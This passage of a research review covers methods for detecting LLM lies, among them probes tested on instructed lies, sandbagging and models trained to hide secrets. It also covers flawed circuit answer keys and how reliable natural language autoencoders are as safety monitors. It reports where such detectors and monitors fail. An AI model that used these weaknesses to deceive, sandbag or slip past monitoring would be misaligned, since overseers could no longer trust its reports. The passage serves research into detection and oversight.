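The evidence for the labels also differs between settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) explains that when a model is instructed to deceive, its reply counts as a lie if it is wrong about a statement the model otherwise gets right. In the Harm Pressure setting, the model is not told to lie. The researchers ask a question in several harmless ways and then in a way that makes the answer sound dangerous. A model that answers correctly only in the harmless versions may be lying to prevent harm. In other settings, the researchers had trained the behaviour or the secret into the model.

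This variety exposed failures that a single kind of lie would have hidden. Cooney and colleagues report that both the instruction-trained probes and an older method, which asks the model unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie, were close to chance in many settings. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold for calling a reply a lie, so a probe can rank replies fairly well and still score near 0.5. In their tests on models trained to hide something, one probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75. Natarajan and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.984 on one Liars' Bench setting, in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie.

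Some of the benchmark's labels are also disputable. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Harm Pressure questions that Llama 3.3 70B had answered. The checker disagreed with the key for 13% of the replies labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. A wrong key doesn't necessarily make the label wrong, since a model that abandons its usual answer under pressure might be lying even if that answer was mistaken. But ambiguous questions may produce different answers when the wording changes, which would explain why they are more common among the supposed lies. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affects the benchmark's results.

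### What the probes detect

Several studies from 2026 tested whether the probes had learned something other than deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. How the researchers described dishonesty therefore largely determined what the probe could detect. With the standard wording, the average AUROC over ten test sets was 0.689. Choosing the best wording on separate validation examples raised it to 0.721, and choosing it for each test set after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. The team presents this last figure as a ceiling, since this kind of selection inflated the brain-scan results.

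Yoo and Skapars found that probes also transfer unevenly between scenarios whose labels come from the same source. Using a small Llama model, they trained a probe on the role-playing replies, and it scored 0.874 on the insider-trading confirmations but only 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained on sandbagging scored 0.869 on sandbagging, so the activations contained the relevant information, but the first probe had learned a different direction from the role-playing examples.

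von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each false answer came with a character prompt and each true one with an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The team therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. In a separate test, they asked questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" and required the answer in square brackets. The probes had to compare "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it.

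The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 0 would mean that every false answer ranks above every true one:

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

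In the last test, the obedient answer is always false, so a score of 0.170 for detecting truth is also a score of 0.830 for detecting obedience. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how such a reversal can arise when the true answer and the answer the task calls for agree in every training example, as "doctor" and "male" did for the translation neuron.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on questions where the instructions required a false answer, so its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, as they acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 with the same character prompt is better evidence. But one earlier probe passed all their tests for specific confusions on a newer model, Gemma 4, and still scored 0.171 with the same character prompt, so there are probably other confusions they didn't test for.

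The middle column also depends on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, because false information can harm users whatever the model's reason for giving it. Cooney and colleagues warn that role-play prompts may lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief. If this happens, the conspiracy theorist's answers are honest, the labels should be reversed, and a score of 0 would be perfect. The arithmetic test avoids this dispute because it involves no character.

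### Labels from facts and incentives

The best reply to Smith and colleagues is that some labels don't require insight into a model's mind. If a tool reports three failed tests and the model tells the user that all the tests passed, the transcript shows that the statement is false and that the model had the correct information. If a model gives one answer when an incentive puts pressure on it and reliably gives another when the incentive is removed, the second answer is also a reasonable guide to what it believes.

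In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts and labelled replies by whether they contradicted something established earlier in the conversation. They had Claude Fable 5 check the labels and estimated an error rate of 0.74%. Because Claude worked from a definition similar to theirs, this shows that they applied their definition consistently, but not that the definition was the right one.

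They then tested their probes on falsehoods that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript. In one test, they kept only exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, and added a hint that sometimes changed the answer. A hint is also evidence, so the model might have changed its mind. The team reduced this problem by asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. If the hint had changed its answer, "yes" was false even if the model had changed its mind. On medium-sized and larger models, their most complex probe scored close to 1, but so did a simple comparison of the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no".

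In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and a Claude model rated the answers out of 100 for deceptiveness. Every probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The team used only answers rated above 90 or below 10, so these scores, too, exclude the doubtful cases.

These results make it unlikely that the probes had only learned to spot contradictions in a text. But the results only concern known falsehoods, and Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude deceptive intent and true but misleading statements from their definition. A trader who tells a manager that "the market looked favourable", and leaves out the inside tip, misleads the manager without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports that some open models can reliably deceive in this way. The definition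 also includes falsehoods that mislead nobody, such as those a user has asked for.

It is still hard to label a statement as a lie when nothing else shows what the model believes. One of the models Hollinsworth and colleagues tested had been trained to do badly at maths and deny it, and their probe scored only 0.63 on its denials. After further experiments, they argued that the model probably didn't believe it had this goal, so the label was wrong, not the probe. The score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour, which gives their argument some support. But if researchers may revise a label when a probe disagrees with it, they need evidence about the belief that doesn't come from the probe. Cooney and colleagues point out that finding such evidence is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore include only lies that some other method has already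 identified, and scores on it don't show how many of the remaining lies a probe would miss.

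## Published circuit descriptions used as the answer key

Researchers who study circuits need correct answers to test their methods against, but nobody has them for most behaviours of a language model. Many have therefore used an earlier team's published description of a circuit as the answer key, so the people testing a new method don't write their own labels. But the description also came from interpretability research, and any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the key.

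### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The best-known description explains how a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, performs this task. The model ranked the correct name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

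The team concentrated on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives weights to that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from them in proportion to the weights. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 heads do most of the work, and sorted them into seven classes:

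| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
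| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | eight heads | Copy the name if the name movers are removed |

Together, these heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains.

To find the heads, the team worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activation with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the path to a chosen later component. Then they measured the drop in the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John". They tested the heads' proposed roles in separate experiments. For each name mover, they calculated what it would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top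 five resulting words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When the team replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This test of faithfulness can miss heads that do the same job as others. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, which is how the team discovered the backups. They therefore added a test of completeness. If F is the average logit difference, M the model, C the circuit and K a set of heads removed from both, then

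|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The team also listed checks of the duplicate token and induction heads that they had skipped for lack of time. They presented the circuit as a good explanation with known gaps.

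In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found another gap by inserting "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names then occur twice, so the three-step algorithm should fail, but the isolated circuit did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.722 against 2.118. After a third "Mary", the figures were 3.174 and 1.227. This happened because the procedure for isolating the circuit cuts the duplicate token heads off from every name except the second "John", so they can mark only "John" as repeated. When the team searched for new circuits on these sentences, they found all the original heads, with some extra connections, so the list of heads generalized better to them than the algorithm did.

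### From description to answer key

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated part of the search for circuits in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their program, ACDC, starts with every connection between the model's components and tries removing them one at a time, leaving a connection out if its removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. To score the program, they treated the connections in a published circuit as correct and all others as incorrect, a metric they called "imperfect". In one task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On this task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

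This is good evidence that ACDC can reproduce work that once took researchers a lot of time. It is weaker evidence that the 68 connections are the right ones, because ACDC automates the kind of patching that the earlier researchers did by hand. The two results can agree even if a flaw in that procedure affects both. ACDC's score also goes down if it finds a real connection that the earlier team missed.

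Researchers continued to judge later methods against published circuits. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) used them as a "reference standard" and credited its own method with finding the backup name movers, which other methods struggled to do. But these heads don't normally copy the name to the output, so a method that leaves them out can lose points even if it describes the intact network accurately. *IBCircuit* (2026) also counted a component as correct if it belonged to the canonical circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released *CircuitKIT*, a toolkit with thirteen discovery algorithms, seven of which they had validated only on the IOI task in GPT-2. They point out that switching off the rest of the network in a different way can reverse the ranking of methods when circuits are scored by faithfulness, the obvious alternative.

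### An agent that repeats published research

By 2026 researchers were also using published circuits to judge natural-language explanations. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. Two of the circuits perform the IOI task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others compare years, complete acronyms, recall the colours of objects, and keep track of which object is in which box.

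The agent could inspect attention weights, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which shows the words a component's output would favour if the model stopped there. In each round it analysed the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and chose new experiments. It used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 matched it to the group where the original paper had placed the component.

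Haklay and colleagues found the agent competitive with the human researchers, though it rarely matched them perfectly. A much simpler baseline, in which Claude received the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote its explanation in a single step, did about as well. The team still sees value in the agent's approach because it tested its ideas on new sentences, such as one about a company sending a proposal to a client. The score doesn't count such tests. But the similar scores are also what one would expect if the extra experiments hadn't improved the explanations.

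The judging method required GPT-5 to choose a published description even if none was right. Naming neurons from a fixed list has the same weakness. The circuit for comparing years has only two descriptions, so a random choice would be correct half the time.

### Errors in the key

Some of the agent's disagreements with the key led the team to doubt it. An earlier paper had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The name is therefore a poor general description of the head, though it may still be accurate for IOI sentences, which are much more uniform than ordinary text.

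In the box-tracking circuit, the original paper labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they find the object in the right box and copy it to the output. The team tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 gave their highest attention to the correct object in at least half of the examples, and one did so in just 2%. Another head, 24.5, favoured a wrong object in 66% of cases when the team applied the logit lens. The results of a third test fit the label better. The team replaced each head's value with one from a different prompt, which noticeably raised the probability of the correct answer in at most 18% of cases, so few of the heads seemed to suppress the correct answer. The 40 heads probably have several different roles.

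In such cases an agent would lose points for describing a head accurately and gain them for repeating the published mistake. The score could not have revealed the problem, because every disagreement with the published answer counts as the agent's error. The team found it by running new experiments on the models.

### Reciting the circuit from memory

An agent can also match the answer key by recalling the published circuit from its training data. The team gave Claude one example sentence and no tools, then asked it about the IOI circuit. Claude listed the correct heads for five of the seven classes, and the only errors in those five lists were two extra duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled part of the circuit, correctly naming heads 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers. It credited the study to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues did the work mainly at Redwood Research.

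The agent's ordinary output did not make this obvious. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and usually described the heads in different words from the original paper. Its answers also contained mistakes, even though it could recite most of the answer key.

Claude could guess some answers without remembering them. It reported no knowledge of the box-tracking circuit, but suggested an algorithm much like the published one: link each object to its box, find the box the question asks about, and copy the object. Anyone who knows the task could suggest a similar one. A match with the published description therefore shows little about the model's internals unless the description contains something hard to guess.

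To find out whether Claude relied on memory for IOI, the team corrupted the results of its experiments. They mixed each set of numbers with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The results ranged from intact at α = 0 to completely shuffled at α = 1. If Claude had only recited the published circuit from memory, its accuracy should have stayed the same throughout. Accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7 but then dropped sharply for both the agent and the one-shot baseline, so memory alone can't explain their performance.

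The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because Claude may have used its memory to fill in what the noise obscured, or the results may still have contained enough information. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention in every sentence, and the shuffling moves that 0.8 to a different token each time. At α = 0.6, "Mary" still gets at least 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in every sentence, while a random token gets 0.48. The noise is stronger in any one sentence, but over ten sentences only "Mary" stands out consistently. At α = 0.9, "Mary" is guaranteed only 0.08.

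The experiment also can't show how much memory helped when the results were clear. The prompt told Claude to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might have followed results that contradicted its memory and still used that memory to interpret results that agreed with it. Testing the agent on a circuit with no published description would more cleanly separate what it remembered from what it inferred from the results.

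### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues proposed a measure that doesn't need published descriptions. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has two sets of weights that can be exchanged separately. The query and key weights (KQ) determine which tokens it attends to, and the value and output weights (OV) determine what it copies from them. The team swapped each set between two heads and compared the model's next-word probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

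d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD after the KQ swap + √JSD after the OV swap)

They averaged this over 40 examples and used it to score ways of grouping the heads. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for five of the six circuits. The last column shows the rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the experts' grouping, where 1 means both measures rank the systems' groupings in the same order.

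| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, mean | One-shot, mean | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.739 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.034 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.506 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.318 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.378 |

The distances come from the model's behaviour, so the experts' opinions can't affect them. But the team's evidence that the measure works is largely that expert groups score higher than random ones and that its rankings tend to agree with the experts'. The team is therefore validating the measure against the expert groups it is meant to replace as the answer key. The measure and the experts could have disagreed, so their agreement on IOI in GPT-2 small gives some support to both. Random groups are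 easy to outscore, though, and the agreement can't show which is right when the measure and the experts differ.

They do differ on Pythia-160M, where the correlation is close to zero. The measure may have failed there, or the key may be wrong, since this is the circuit that contains head 2.6. The groups may also be part of the problem, because four of the seven contain a single head and so have no within-group distance to measure. On three of the five circuits, the agent's best grouping scored higher than the experts', with 0.30 against 0.16 for acronyms. The agent may have improved on the published grouping, but this was the best of many runs, and picking the best run favours lucky ones.

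Another limit of the measure is that two heads that both do very little would look interchangeable, because swapping them changes almost nothing. The measure also doesn't use the descriptions, so it can't detect a wrong name. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept and don't present it as a solution to all the problems they found.

### Ties between heads

Even with a perfect key, researchers would still have to decide how to compare a circuit with it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, show how much this choice can matter. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They trained one version so that 75% of its weights were zero, then asked whether it used the same attention heads as the ordinary version.

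Sheng and Fu took the ten highest-scoring heads from each circuit and calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the two lists. The average was 0.666, about what two lists sharing eight heads would give. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' position in the network's numbering, which favoured the same heads in both lists. When they broke ties at random instead, the IoU fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores hadn't changed. Comparing groups of connections gave an overlap of 0.163, statistically indistinguishable from a random baseline of 0.155.

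Other findings were more robust. Different extraction methods gave the same ranking of training conditions by circuit size. Sheng and Fu removed the components that appeared in circuits for compound proofs but not in circuits for the simpler proofs that make them up. In the version with 75% of its weights at zero, accuracy on compound proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed at 99.5% or above. This effect doesn't depend on a tie-breaking rule for comparing two lists. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers report how they extracted and compared circuits, including the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline.

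### Continuing review by outsiders

Corrections to a published circuit often appear where the people who use it as an answer key won't see them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a forum comment in which a researcher rechecked the IOI circuit with a stricter method. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, though the researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Lan and colleagues also describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results couldn't be compared.

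Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where anyone can attach replications, failed experiments and objections to a specific claim after publication. It would also record how claims depend on each other, so that a correction to one could trigger a warning about those that rely on it. If such a system existed for head 2.6, people who use the Pythia circuit as an answer key could learn that the head's label was in doubt. The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need active users to work.

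They did build a small tool that uses a language model to check written explanations against a list of ten items, such as whether the heads are necessary and whether the authors tested a null baseline. On a toy explanation of the IOI circuit, the tool passed eight items and flagged two, because the explanation included no results from several random seeds and no analysis of what happens when components tie during pruning. Sheng and Fu's results suggest that the second omission can matter a lot. But the tool only reads the explanation and runs no experiments on the model, so it could pass an explanation that describes the right checks but gives a head the wrong name.

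## Descriptions of activations written by a second language model

Claude's memory of the IOI circuit made its accounts of attention heads hard to judge, and verbalizers raise a similar problem. A verbalizer is a language model that receives the activations of another model, called the target, and describes them in words. It can use any word in its vocabulary, so researchers don't have to list concepts beforehand. But it can also draw on what it learned about the world in training to write a plausible description that depends little on the activations.

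Researchers hope that verbalizers will convey privileged information, meaning information that can be found in a model's internals but not in its input text. If the target model is processing a question about the United States, the description "about the United States" isn't privileged, because anyone can learn that by reading the question. The description "suspects a trick question" would be privileged if it were true.

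### A baseline that sees only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two verbalization methods on questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate them. For example, the target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. One method, Patchscopes, needs no training. It inserts the activation of a single token into the verbalizer's prompt, repeats this at every layer of the verbalizer, and counts as correct if any of the answers is right. The other, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the activations of every token at one layer.

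The baseline was the same language model with the text and the question but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question for two models with 8 billion parameters, each of which served as both target and verbalizer:

| Method | What it receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
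| Baseline | Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

These questions can't show that a verbalizer conveys privileged information, since a model without activations does as well or better. However, LIT may still use the activations, because on Llama 3 it beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin for athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and playing positions (0.66 against 0.59).

LIT never sees the text, so a defender of verbalizers could argue that its answers must come from the target's internal processing. Li and colleagues tested this by training a separate model on 8.8 million passages to recover a text from its activations. They then gave the recovered text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3, again without activations. When the recovery model had the activations of all tokens, this method averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. When it had only one token's activation, the recovered texts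 were poorer and the best average was about 0.31.

The experiment rules out the defender's reply by showing that the activations contain enough of the text to answer the questions. LIT's scores are therefore no evidence against the possibility that it works by recovering the text, though the experiment doesn't show that it works this way.

### When the two models know different facts

Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target on their biographies to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. Each person had a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the person's name. In a second, the team shuffled the attributes among the people. In a third, both the people and the attributes were fantasy inventions.

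LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted the names, but only 3% of the time after they were shuffled. Its answers matched the original stereotypes better than the shuffled facts the target had learned, so the verbalizer was probably guessing from the names. On the fantasy version, both verbalizers scored zero for all six attributes, although the team had confirmed that the target knew the facts.

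The team then trained the verbalizer on fantasy facts. LIT averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35 when the target model had also been trained on those facts, and 0.27 and 0.37 when it had not. A faithful verbalizer should have scored far worse in the second case, because the target's activations did not contain the facts.

A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the verbalizer found it in the target. The experiment is weaker evidence that verbalizers can't read a target's knowledge at all, because the team took activations only from the first 15 layers, where the facts may not have been easy to find. A linear probe trained on the activations averaged about 0.25, no better than the verbalizers. When both models knew the facts, each attribute also had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

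### Why a model may describe itself best

Several studies have found that models explain their own activations better than other models can, and have taken this as a sign of privileged access. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the advantage comes from the architecture. A model's layers already work with activations in its own format, while a different model must first translate them. A copy of the target model would therefore explain the activations better than a different model would, even if it had no special ability to examine itself.

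Li and colleagues' results fit this argument. When they trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations with LIT, it scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six kinds of question, whereas Llama 3 scored between 0.41 and 0.84 when reading its own. Either model could easily answer many of these questions from the text, so the difference is better evidence about translation between models than about self-knowledge. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) also treats the problem as translation, and trains a single decoder to explain several other models after aligning their activations with text.

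Singh and colleagues also applied a text-only check to self-reports. In an earlier study, a model had learned from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words' embeddings predicted the labels as well as the model did. When the team replaced the labels with ones unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

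### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a way to train a verbalizer without questions or answers. The method starts with two copies of the target. The activation verbalizer (AV) receives an activation h where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a short text z. The activation reconstructor (AR) is trained to rebuild h from z alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which works like an SAE with English in place of the list of features.

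Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor can use its text to rebuild the activation more accurately. As with SAEs, the researchers report the share of variance explained, which reached 0.6–0.8 for their NLAs on three Claude models.

Unmodified copies of the target model produced nonsense, so the team first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt asked Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and the team admits that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". In later training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of these summaries.

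This removes human labels from the score. The activation comes from the target model, and nobody has to decide whether "legal text" is the right description of it. A description that omits important information can lower the score, so the test avoids the circularity of testing a probe on its maker's own labels.

But the score depends on what the reconstructor can do with the words, not on what they mean to a human reader. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the two agree. Let r be any reversible rule for rewriting texts, such as exchanging "legal" and "culinary" wherever they occur. If the verbalizer writes r(z) and the reconstructor undoes the rule before it starts, then

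AR(r⁻¹(r(z))) = AR(z)

The score is exactly the same, but a person would now read that a statute is culinary. The initial training on Claude's summaries and the penalty for departing from them are mainly what keep the words close to their usual meanings. Another model's guesses about the target's internal processing therefore still shape the vocabulary, even though they don't enter the score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so their NLAs rely mostly on ordinary meaning. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), which used small artificial models whose contents were known exactly, found that in all five standard training runs the reconstructor had come to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could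 make much less use of that wording.

### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

A description can score well even if it is false and written in plain English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description containing two claims, that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim alone may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation. If so, someone could delete the second claim, or replace it with a false one, while lowering the score little or not at all.

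Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much falsehood an NLA can get away with. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the code Anthropic had released. One started from Claude's normal summaries. For the other, they told Claude to make every statement false. The results after training were:

| Initial summaries | Variance explained | Claims judged plausible |
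|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Much less accurate descriptions therefore scored only 0.02 lower on reconstruction. The main reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, still scored 0.67 on reconstruction.

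The training did remove some useless text. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, the sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within 100 training steps. Because it was the same in every summary, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training is less likely to remove a false statement that varies with the passage, since that variation can carry useful information.

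*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of an error that might help a reconstructor. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description gave three other names, including "Tracy Ellzell", whose ending resembles that of the right name.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

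Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text, since anyone can compare those with the text. Claims about its general theme were right more often than claims about names or details. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, Zhang and Turner report that 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and don't rely on single statements.

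They also deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. Because of this difference, they expected training to reduce errors, but the error rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%.

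Dingeto replaced specific claims in the descriptions from Anthropic's released Qwen NLA with false ones. The replacement noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the result suggests that the reconstruction score depends much more on the gist of a description than on its details.

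Lek and colleagues examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model judged 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions to be unsupported or contradicted by the text. The descriptions are still informative, since another model that saw only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Denamganaï shows why both results are possible. Finding the right conversation among unrelated ones takes only a rough idea of its subject. A safety monitor has to make finer distinctions, such as whether a user asked about trademark or copyright. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each conversation, edited it to make similar but false versions, and had a language model rank them. On the scoring scale, 0% is the model's performance with the wrong evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. The model scored 92–100% with the transcript.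 With the NLA's descriptions, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma.

### A cause found in the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report a case in which evidence from outside the NLA supported its descriptions. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations with five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

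The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. They searched the data and found examples. Neither Claude's summaries nor the reconstruction score influenced the training files, which existed before the NLA, so the search could have refuted the hypothesis.

The search confirmed the researchers' hypothesis about the cause more directly than it confirmed any particular NLA description. Someone could have suspected a translation error from the Russian answers to English prompts alone. The NLA added evidence that the model represented the language early. Retraining without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour. One successful search also doesn't show how often NLA descriptions mislead researchers.

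Interventions supported other descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the team edited the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time, so the reconstructed direction affects the output. But as with the "desperate" vector, this doesn't establish that the words describe the direction's normal role.

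Later studies used models trained to conceal a secret word. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave an NLA the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a control in which three models with different secret words processed the same text. Each model's own word appeared in the descriptions at 12–25% of positions. Because the text was identical, inferring it from the activations could not have revealed which word belonged to which model.

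This is good evidence that an NLA can convey privileged information. The verbalizer was trained only on the original model, so its training couldn't have included the secret. Li and colleagues got zero with their fantasy facts, but they used different verbalizers, and naming a familiar word is probably easier than reporting an invented fact about an invented person.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

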